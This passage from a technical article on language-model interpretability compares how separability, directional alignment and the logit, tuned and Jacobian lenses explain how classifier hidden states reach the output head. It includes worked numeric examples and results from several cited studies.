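where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Accuracy is 97.7% at 0°, 84.1% at 60° and 50% at 90°. Separability stays at 97.7% throughout, because the clusters themselves haven't changed.

Moderate misalignment reduces accuracy only slightly here, to 95.8% at 30°. But random directions in a large space are usually nearly perpendicular. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, an angle of about 89°. At that angle, the head's accuracy would be about 51%.

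The effect of an angle also depends on the distance between the clusters. If each cluster's centre were ten standard deviations from the boundary, accuracy would be 95.9% even at 80°, so a low cosine does not necessarily mean that the head will fail.

Accuracy can also fall when $\theta$ is 0°. If every hidden state shifts by two standard deviations towards $A$, the centre of class $B$ lands on the head's boundary. The head then labels nearly all of $A$ correctly but only half of $B$, for an accuracy of about 75%.

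### The measures and what they miss

Yang and colleagues compute several measures at each layer. For datasets with more than two labels, they compute most of these for each pair of labels and average the results.

They estimate separability with a logistic probe trained on half of the hidden states and tested on the other half. Such a probe normally also learns an offset, so it can correct for a shift like the one above, but the head can't. With at most 500 training texts, the probe may also miss the best direction, so its accuracy is not a strict upper limit on the head's accuracy.

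Output alignment is the accuracy of the output head when applied directly to a layer's hidden states, skipping the remaining layers, a method known as the logit lens. At the final layer, output alignment equals the model's ordinary accuracy. It reflects every kind of mismatch with the head but doesn't distinguish between them. A score near zero could mean that the model has the two labels reversed, or that a word like "the" outscores both labels on every text.

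Four measures of directional alignment concern the angle more specifically. Let $v$ be the label-difference direction scaled to length 1.

Singular alignment compares $v$ with the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Yang and colleagues subtract the mean hidden state, find the top two such directions by singular value decomposition, and take the larger absolute cosine with $v$. The measure uses these directions as a stand-in for $u^*$, but the hidden states might vary most with the texts' subject or length. It also can't detect reversed labels, because taking the absolute value discards the cosine's sign.

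Variance-based alignment is the share of the total variance that lies along $v$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, it equals

$$\frac{v^\top C v}{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

It counts all variation along $v$, whether or not it has anything to do with the classes.

Mean-based alignment is the gap between the class means along $v$, divided by the typical spread within a class:

$$\frac{v \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)}{s_v}$$

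Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the class means, and $s_v$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two classes along $v$. This measure detects reversed labels, which make it negative, but not a shift common to both classes or interference from other tokens.

Composite alignment is the product of the variance-based and mean-based measures.

Finally, effective dimension measures how many directions the hidden states spread over:

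$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centred hidden states. The effective dimension is 10 if the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, and 1 if all the variance is in one direction. Yang and colleagues treat a fall in effective dimension as an indirect sign of alignment, since the hidden states may be concentrating along the label directions. But the formula doesn't include the label directions, so the hidden states could equally be concentrating along other directions.

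The table below applies these measures to the two Gaussian clusters in a ten-dimensional space. For singular alignment, it uses only the first direction.

| Measure | 0° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the head | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50% |
| Maximum separability | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Singular alignment | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance-based alignment | 36% | 14% | 7% |
| Mean-based alignment | 4 | 2 | 0 |
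| Composite alignment | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Effective dimension | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Composite alignment falls by 80% between 0° and 60°, while accuracy falls by less than 14 points. A sharp rise in composite alignment from one layer to the next may therefore correspond to a modest gain in accuracy. Mean-based alignment follows accuracy most closely here, because accuracy is $\Phi$ of half the mean-based alignment.

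### Separability comes first

Yang and colleagues measured seven models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. They used six main datasets. Three involve classifying single texts, such as film reviews by sentiment (SST-2) or questions by type (TREC). The other three involve classifying how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. Each prompt normally contained eight labelled examples.

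All seven models showed the same two phases. In the early layers, separability rose quickly while directional alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off and the alignment measures rose sharply. Effective dimension increased during the first phase and decreased during the second.

Without examples in the prompt, separability was nearly as high, but alignment rose much less and effective dimension kept increasing. Accuracy was far lower. Llama 3 8B averaged 76.2% with eight examples and 0.3% with none. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by improving alignment. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 raised the alignment measures but hardly changed separability, which fits this account.

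However, an accuracy of 0.3% is far below random guessing among the labels, so the model was mostly producing tokens that aren't labels. This is a different problem from separating the classes along the wrong direction.

An experiment by Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, helps to distinguish these. They calculated the average change that the examples in a prompt make to Llama 3 8B's hidden states, then added a multiple of it to the hidden states from prompts without examples. Applying the unembedding matrix to the sum gave up to about 86% accuracy on SST-2, compared with about 95% for the full prompt. Because they added the same vector for every text, it could only shift the boundary between the two classes and raise the labels above other tokens, not change the direction in which the classes differ. At the best layers, the classes must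 therefore already have been fairly separable along the label-difference direction. The 86% was the best result over many combinations of layers and multiples, and accuracy was much lower on the datasets with more labels.

Choraria and colleagues also replicated the two phases in Llama 3 8B on SST-2, AG News and TREC. Probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the final layers. However, they measured alignment differently, as the cosine between a hidden state and the correct label's unembedding vector. This cosine can rise for both labels at once as the model prepares to output some label. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the order of the phases than for a specific rise along the label-difference direction.

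### When alignment appears

Alignment appears at different depths for different tasks. Yang and colleagues identified the tokens whose unembedding vectors best match the main directions of variation at each layer. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, "negative" became prominent at layer 21 for film reviews. For a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, "objective" appeared only at layer 52.

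Arbitrary labels delayed alignment further. When Yang and colleagues replaced "true", "maybe" and "false" with symbols in one of the sentence-pair tasks, the word "False" still appeared at layer 24, but "@" and "#" didn't appear until layer 45. The words and symbols then competed up to the final layers, and accuracy was lower. The film-review task showed a similar delay. GPT-J's digit labels are also arbitrary, so alignment might come late there too, though fine-tuning could shorten or remove the delay.

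On most datasets, output alignment fell slightly in the last few layers, where directions related to the labels weakened and unrelated ones returned.

Irrelevant variation seems to account for part of the mismatch in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues kept only the ten main directions of variation in a layer's hidden states, restored the mean and applied the output head. This raised accuracy by more than ten points in some layers, especially soon after alignment began to rise. One direction was sometimes enough for two-label tasks, but for TREC, which has six labels, keeping only one or two directions reduced accuracy at every layer.

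Removing parts of the model gives stronger evidence that separability and alignment are distinct. Some attention heads mainly look at the previous token. Others, known as induction heads, look back to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so they can copy a label from an example. Yang and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads that most strongly showed each pattern in Llama 2 70B:

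| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Main change in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | |
| Random heads | 79.1% | Almost none |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% | Separability falls |
| Induction heads | 2.5% | Alignment falls, separability mostly remains |

Without examples in the prompt, disabling the induction heads had practically no effect, because there were no labels to copy.

Neither group fine-tuned its models, and Yang and colleagues leave open how separability and alignment develop during training. The fine-tuned GPT-J gets no worked examples, so it has to align its hidden states in some other way, possibly at a different depth.

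### What a cosine leaves out

A cosine ignores size, but the output head doesn't. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the effect of a change $\Delta h$ in the normalised final hidden state on the gap between two label scores as

$$\Delta h \cdot (E_A - E_B) = \lVert \Delta h \rVert \, \lVert E_A - E_B \rVert \cos\theta$$

Suppose the label-difference vector has length 1.5, and a concept moves the hidden state by 20 units in a direction whose cosine with that vector is only 0.05. The logit gap between the labels then changes by 1.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 1.5, as much as the entire gap for the football tweet.

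Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from reading-comprehension prompts and measured the size of each resulting change separately from its cosine with the label-difference direction. For a representative pair of models, the sizes agreed closely between the two models ($r^2$ = 0.86), but the cosines did not ($r^2$ = 0.20). It is therefore risky to assume that a direction's alignment in Llama will be the same in GPT-J.

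A cosine can also change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes all the scores for a text by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Let $h = (1,0)$, $E_A = (1,0)$ and $E_B = (-1,0)$. Adding $(0,3)$ to both unembedding vectors lowers the cosine between $h$ and $E_A$ from 1 to 0.32. The label difference $E_A - E_B$ remains $(2,0)$, so the shift changes the cosine that Choraria and colleagues use but not Yang and colleagues' measures.

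Comparing with the label difference doesn't solve the whole problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that for any invertible matrix $M$ one can make the replacements

$$E_v \to M E_v, \qquad h \to M^{-\top} h$$

without changing a single score. For example, let $h = (1,1)$ and let the label-difference direction be $(1,0)$, which gives a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second coordinate of the unembedding vectors by ten and shrinking that of the hidden state by ten raises the cosine to 0.995. The opposite change lowers it to 0.1. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

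Output alignment, mean-based alignment and maximum separability stay the same under every such change of coordinates, because they depend only on scores or on the best result over all directions. Singular, variance-based and composite alignment can change, as can effective dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify many common quantities this way in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They note that even a linear probe depends on the choice of coordinates if its training penalises large weights, as standard logistic regression software usually does.

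This objection is weaker for a complete, trained transformer than for its output layer alone. Its weights are fixed and its layers normalise hidden states by their Euclidean length, so you can't freely stretch the coordinates without changing what the layers compute. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour Euclidean geometry, with independent concepts nearly at right angles, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a given model is a fact about that model, but argue that a more general claim needs evidence that the same geometry appears across training runs.

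### An alternative inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular.

To find one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random vocabulary word reveals little about the other's. This narrows the options but still leaves one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these numbers, so they choose the simplest case:

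$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^\top \operatorname{Cov}(E)^{-1} y$$

$\operatorname{Cov}(E)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Under this inner product, adding the direction $\operatorname{Cov}(E)^{-1}(E_A - E_B)$ to a hidden state changes the label and ideally nothing else. This direction can differ from the label-difference direction, $E_A - E_B$. For example, if the unembedding vectors have a variance of 4 in one coordinate and 1 in the other, with no correlation, a label difference of $(1,1)$ gives the direction $(0.25, 1)$, which is 31° away. So a concept that changes only the label might not have a cosine of 1 with the label-difference direction.

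Park and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or semantic relations between words. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, though those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were less so. When they added the male-to-female direction to final hidden states, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the likelihood of "King" relative to "king" barely changed.

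The orthogonality result may mean little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this line of work, reports the same orthogonality "practically everywhere", even where it shouldn't appear. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can add to the effect. This also makes it harder to interpret later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are separable. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with "king" and "queen", which tests predictions rather than angles.

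The choice of inner product may matter especially for concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that in all 17 models examined, concept directions tend to avoid the directions in which unembedding vectors are largest overall. The causal inner product gives more weight to directions with little variance, so it could rank the alignment of such concepts quite differently from an ordinary cosine.

More recently, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no single flat geometry is adequate. They measure the distance between two hidden states by the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities, so the effect of a small step depends on the current prediction. For a classifier that puts nearly all its probability on two labels, with probability $p$ on one of them, their formula implies that a small step $\delta$ has

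$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\big[(E_A - E_B)\cdot\delta\big]^2$$

The same movement along the label-difference direction therefore matters most when the model is undecided. No cosine is needed in this case.

For hidden states on real texts, one can also compare scores directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the covariance of two readouts over many texts, where a readout is the dot product of a fixed vector with the hidden state:

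$$\operatorname{Cov}(v \cdot h,\; w \cdot h) = v^\top \Sigma_h\, w$$

Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This quantity stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation. One could calculate this correlation between a linear readout of a concept and the label-difference score. It would be high if the two rise and fall together across texts, whatever the angle between their vectors, but it would not show that the concept causes the score to change.

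All these alternatives compare vectors within one set of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch did not study intermediate layers. Yao and colleagues warn against treating a direction at one layer as the same direction at another just because the layers have the same number of dimensions.

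## Translated alignment: reading a middle layer in output coordinates

A middle layer can contain the answer in coordinates that the output head can't use. Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and its label-difference direction is $(1, 0)$, so the gap between the two label scores is just the first coordinate of the final hidden state. At some middle layer, the football tweet has the hidden state

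$$h_\ell = (-1,\; 1.5)$$

The second coordinate is positive for harmless tweets and negative for offensive ones. The first coordinate reflects the tweet's length, which has nothing to do with the label. The remaining layers rotate every hidden state clockwise by 90°, taking $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, so the final hidden state is

$$h_{\text{final}} = (1.5,\; 1)$$

The gap is again 1.5, or 82% for "non-offensive". (The example ignores normalisation.)

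At the middle layer, a linear probe would separate the classes perfectly, but the output head would sort the tweets by length. Measuring translated alignment requires a map into final-layer coordinates that is the same for every text. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each apply a different map before the output head.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the previous section used to measure output alignment, has no map at all. It applies only the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$:

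$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

These are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. In the example, the remaining layers add $(2.5, -0.5)$. Without that addition, the gap is −1, so "non-offensive" has a probability of 27% and the model mislabels the tweet.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several later models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

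The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and did the same for the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used was 0.0068 bits. In a classifier with digit labels, a constant bias towards one digit could be mistaken for evidence for that label.

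### Drift between layers and the tuned lens

All layers share one residual stream, but the training objective depends only on the final output, so earlier layers need not use the same coordinates as the output.

Belrose and colleagues looked for drift by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers. For layers $k$ and $\ell$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_k, \Sigma_\ell \rangle_F}{\lVert \Sigma_k \rVert_F \, \lVert \Sigma_\ell \rVert_F}$$

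where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate this measure. Without them, the similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. At the final layer the covariance often changes sharply, which is bad news for a method that treats every layer as if it were the last.

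But covariance is only a rough guide. If the two coordinates in the example were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the rotation would leave the covariance matrix unchanged and the similarity would be 1, even though the head can't use the middle layer at all.

The tuned lens corrects for drift with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

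Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. They freeze the model and train each translator to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final probabilities to those of the lens. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. In GPT-J, each $A_\ell$ would have about 17 million entries, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would need about 200 million. They found that such unembedding matrices also take longer to train and often perform worse.

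In the example, the tuned lens can match the model exactly with $(0, 1)$ as the first row of $A_\ell$ and an offset of zero, which gives a gap of 1.5. With only two labels, the second row could be anything, because it doesn't affect their scores. A full vocabulary constrains the other rows too.

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-2. (Perplexity measures how badly a set of probabilities predicts the actual next token.) A translator trained for one layer also usually worked at nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss grew as the covariance matrices became less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This transfer between layers is better evidence of gradual drift than the covariances alone, because a translator would fail after a rotation that left the covariance unchanged.

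### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its map comes from derivatives, with no training to match the output. The derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the effect of every small change at that layer. The lens uses its average:

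$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The average runs over prompts, positions $t$ in each prompt, and positions $t' \ge t$. To compute it, one runs the model on a prompt and then backpropagates from each coordinate of the final hidden state to every earlier layer. That takes one backward pass per coordinate, or 4,096 per prompt for a model as wide as GPT-J, although one can batch these passes. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each.

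If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the example, the derivative of the rotation is the rotation itself, for every tweet:

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell h_\ell = (1.5,\; 1)$$

So the Jacobian lens also gives the right gap of 1.5.

The same translation works for a concept direction $d$. Its direct alignment is $(E_A - E_B) \cdot d$, and its translated alignment is $(E_A - E_B) \cdot J_\ell d$. The direction $(0, 1)$, which carries the evidence about offensiveness, scores 0 directly and 1 after translation. With a tuned lens, $A_\ell$ replaces $J_\ell$, and the offset drops out because it is the same with or without the concept.

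### What the gaps between the lenses mean

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens agree in the example only because the remaining layers are so simple. The table adds three variations. Each entry is the score gap between the labels, and positive values favour "non-offensive".

| What the remaining layers do | Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
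| Rotate, then subtract 2 from the first coordinate | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Take the label from other tokens | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rotate clockwise on half of the prompts and anticlockwise on the rest | 1.5 or −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 from every tweet's first coordinate doesn't change the derivative, so the Jacobian lens doesn't detect the shift. The tuned lens captures it in its offset. A difference between the logit lens and the tuned lens can therefore come from a constant shift, a change of coordinates or both. To separate them, one can train the offset alone and then the full translator. A constant shift can't explain any further improvement from adding the matrix.

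When the label comes from other tokens, the tuned lens can still predict it from a correlated feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the last token's hidden state holds only the topic, $(0, 1)$ for football and $(0, -1)$ for politics. The remaining layers don't use the topic and instead use attention to find insults elsewhere in the tweet. The final gap is 1.5 for 80% of football tweets and −1.5 for the rest, and the proportions are reversed for politics. The best tuned lens gives every football tweet a 69% probability of being non-offensive, a gap of 0.8. The Jacobian lens gives a gap of 0, because changing the topic wouldn't change the label.

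As with a linear probe, a successful translation shows that the layer contains information about the output in other coordinates, but not that the model uses it. The tuned lens can also differ from the model's output when the layer contains all the information needed to produce it, because the remaining layers may combine several coordinates in a way that no fixed linear map can reproduce.

The last row of the table matters for GPT-J's digit labels. If half of the prompts list "non-offensive" as option 0 and half list it as option 1, the same evidence raises the score of "0" in one half and lowers it in the other, so the average derivative is zero even though the model uses the evidence every time. In ordinary web text, too, an insult has no consistent effect on whether the next token is "0" or "1". A Jacobian lens fitted to such text would probably show almost no link between an insult concept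 and the digits, even in a classifier that relied on the concept for every tweet.

Gurnee and colleagues average over general text to separate what a direction tends to make the model output from its role in one particular prompt. Someone studying a classifier would want to know the direction's role in classification prompts, so averaging over those prompts would make more sense.

### Can the translator supply the answer itself?

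Like the trained network in ConceptSHAP's test, a translator might work out the answer instead of finding it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, discuss the same problem for probes. A standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real labels}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random labels}}$$

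If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success says little about the layer.

Belrose and colleagues reply that the tuned lens is trained on the model's own final probabilities rather than the true labels, so training doesn't push it to learn information the model lacks. This is a good answer to the worry that the lens adds outside knowledge. But the remaining layers produce those probabilities, and the training objective rewards a translator for predicting them from an earlier layer. With the football and politics tweets, the lens bases its prediction on a topic that the model doesn't use, even though it learns nothing that the model lacks.

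Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h_{\setminus v})\big)\big]$$

where $h_{\setminus v}$ is the hidden state with its component along $v$ replaced by the average value. They searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed each one from the model itself. The two influences had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model. That counts against the idea that the lens relies mainly on signals the model ignores, at least at that layer.

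A direction could still affect the tuned lens's output and the model's output differently. To test this in Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the most influential part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another text and compared the resulting changes in the two sets of probabilities. The changes agreed more at later layers, so the tuned lens is a less reliable guide to the model's computation in early layers.

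Another problem, which Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps. On one prompt that requires several steps of recall, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens predicts what kind of token is coming and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. It would then need only the information that the answer is a colour to output "red".

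In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, and without the offset its output was nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage in those layers came from the offset, which is the same for every text. If the model labels 70% of tweets non-offensive and is nearly certain of each label, an offset that always gives "non-offensive" a 70% probability would improve the average KL divergence without using the tweet's text. Reports of tuned-lens results for a classifier should therefore include the score of the best constant prediction.

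### Tests of the Jacobian lens

To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. The sets cover multi-step recall, association, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming and spelling mistakes. For each prompt, they checked whether the concept appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results over many values of $k$.

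The Jacobian lens performed best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step recall and association, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens performed worst overall and found almost nothing on the association and rhyming prompts. The next token on those prompts is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

On the multi-step recall prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction. Exchanging one concept for another also flipped the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions, in all three sizes of Claude tested.

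The order reversed, however, when the lenses were compared on agreement with the model's own next-token probabilities. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. Still, the best lens depends on what it is used for.

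The results also depend on depth. No lens gave meaningful output in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly failed. From about 62% onwards the logit lens also found useful concepts, and in the last few layers all three lenses gave the predicted next token. An example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, fits this order, though it covers only one prompt. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the method, applies the Jacobian and logit lenses to "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

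### The opposite result on GPT-2

An independent experimenter found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in GPT-2. The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the other. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43.

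A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its derivatives matched those measured by slightly changing the hidden states. The main fit used only 30 sequences, but fitting on 150 gave the same result, and Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on their tests. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it remained far behind.

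The Jacobian lens did better, winning at 7 of the 11 layers, after the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries of $J_\ell$ to zero. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can rank the right token well without using the text.

This test measured how well the lens ranks the model's next token, which is close to the one comparison that the Jacobian lens also lost in Claude. On this point, the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper. The test didn't score intermediate concepts, as the other tests did, so it doesn't show whether the lens can find them in GPT-2.

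The experimenter also tested the lens on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its stated purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave those tokens log-probabilities about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, a factor of at least 3,000. In GPT-2 medium, the difference was 5 to 7 nats. This result is a more serious problem for the claim that the lens shows what a model is disposed to output later. However, an intermediate concept such as "Mars" may never appear in the text, and most of the tokens that do appear are ordinary words that need no hidden reasoning.

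A fairer test would use prompts with known intermediate steps, if one could find steps that a model as small as GPT-2 performs. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, so a translation has less to correct.

The tuned lens is the natural choice for finding the earliest layer from which one can predict the label a text classifier will output, with a constant prediction as the baseline. An averaged derivative is better suited to testing whether a concept would push the output towards a label, but only if the average is over the right prompts.

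### Shared input and output embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, a practice known as weight tying. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that weight tying hinders translation in early layers, even though every token would already enter the model in output coordinates.

They first compared the two matrices in a version of OLMo-1B that keeps them separate. The average cosine between a token's embedding and its unembedding vector was 0.01. The best rotation raised it to 0.44 and the best linear map to 0.57. So even for the same token in the same model, input and output coordinates agree only after translation, and then only moderately. (A flexible map can find some agreement between random vectors too, so these figures are somewhat generous.)

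In the version of OLMo-1B with weight tying, the shared matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. After a linear map, the shared matrix's cosine similarity was 0.72 to the output matrix and 0.53 to the input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues trace this to early training, when about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix comes from its use as the output matrix. Multiplying the input part of the gradient by five reduced the shared matrix's similarity to the untied output matrix, as expected, but only from 0.384 to 0.369.

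They then trained tuned lenses and measured the KL divergence that remained at the input layer:

| Tied model | Untied model | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits |

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers of tied models have to work with embeddings suited to a different purpose, which makes their hidden states harder to align with the output.

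The two largest differences may reflect the training of the lenses more than the models themselves. A uniform guess over GPT-Neo's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can't have a KL divergence above 15.6 bits, and for Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 the limit is 17.2. The lenses for the tied models did worse than that, so their training probably hadn't found a good map. Weight tying could be the reason, because with a shared matrix an untrained lens tends to predict the token the model has just received, which is usually wrong. If the translators started from the identity matrix, as those of Belrose and colleagues did, the ones for tied models had to change more in the same number of training steps.

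The OLMo comparison doesn't have this problem, and its two models share an architecture, though not exactly the same training data. It suggests a real but smaller penalty of about 2 bits. Lopardo and colleagues had only one training run per setting and caution that later layers may make up for the difference.

In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 comparisons, the tied and untied models began to converge at around layer 10. GPT-J keeps its input and output matrices separate, so weight tying can't explain a drop in its middle layers.

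## Downstream effect: which concepts the remaining layers use

A concept can determine the label even if it is perpendicular to every vector in the output head, because a later layer can respond to it by adding a vector that changes the label scores. In the previous section's rotation example, the label-difference direction was $(1, 0)$ and the evidence about offensiveness lay along $(0, 1)$. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the remaining layers perform the rotation by adding $(1, -1)$ for each unit of $(0, 1)$, which gives $(1, 0)$. This increases the gap between the label scores by 1, all of which comes from the added vector because the concept itself contributes 0.

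### Direct and indirect effects

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, call these two contributions the direct and the indirect effect. For a small change in the activation $z_j$ of a concept $d_j$ at layer $\ell$, and ignoring normalisation, the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial z_j} = (E_A - E_B)^\top (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})\, d_j$$

Here $J_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds with respect to the hidden state it receives. With two remaining layers, the product expands to

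$$I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The identity $I$ is the direct effect, the only term the logit lens measures. The other terms are the first layer's response to the concept, the second layer's response to the concept, and the second layer's response to the first layer's response.

The Jacobian lens averages this product over many prompts, so opposite effects on different prompts can cancel, as with the digit labels in the previous section. Computing the product on a single prompt avoids this cancellation.

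Part of the indirect effect can come from attention. A concept in the last token's hidden state may influence which earlier tokens that token attends to, even if the output head could not use the concept. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for such concepts in the model's weights. It estimates how much attention each SAE feature would direct to every other feature in the next layer, and selects the features that concentrate their attention on a few targets.

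Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer responds only to the part of a concept that lies in a small subspace specific to that layer. They tested this in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They took 1,000 SAE features from each layer and computed how every later layer responds to them. They then fitted a rank-64 linear map from features to responses for each pair of layers. Maps into the same later layer overlapped substantially more than maps into different ones.

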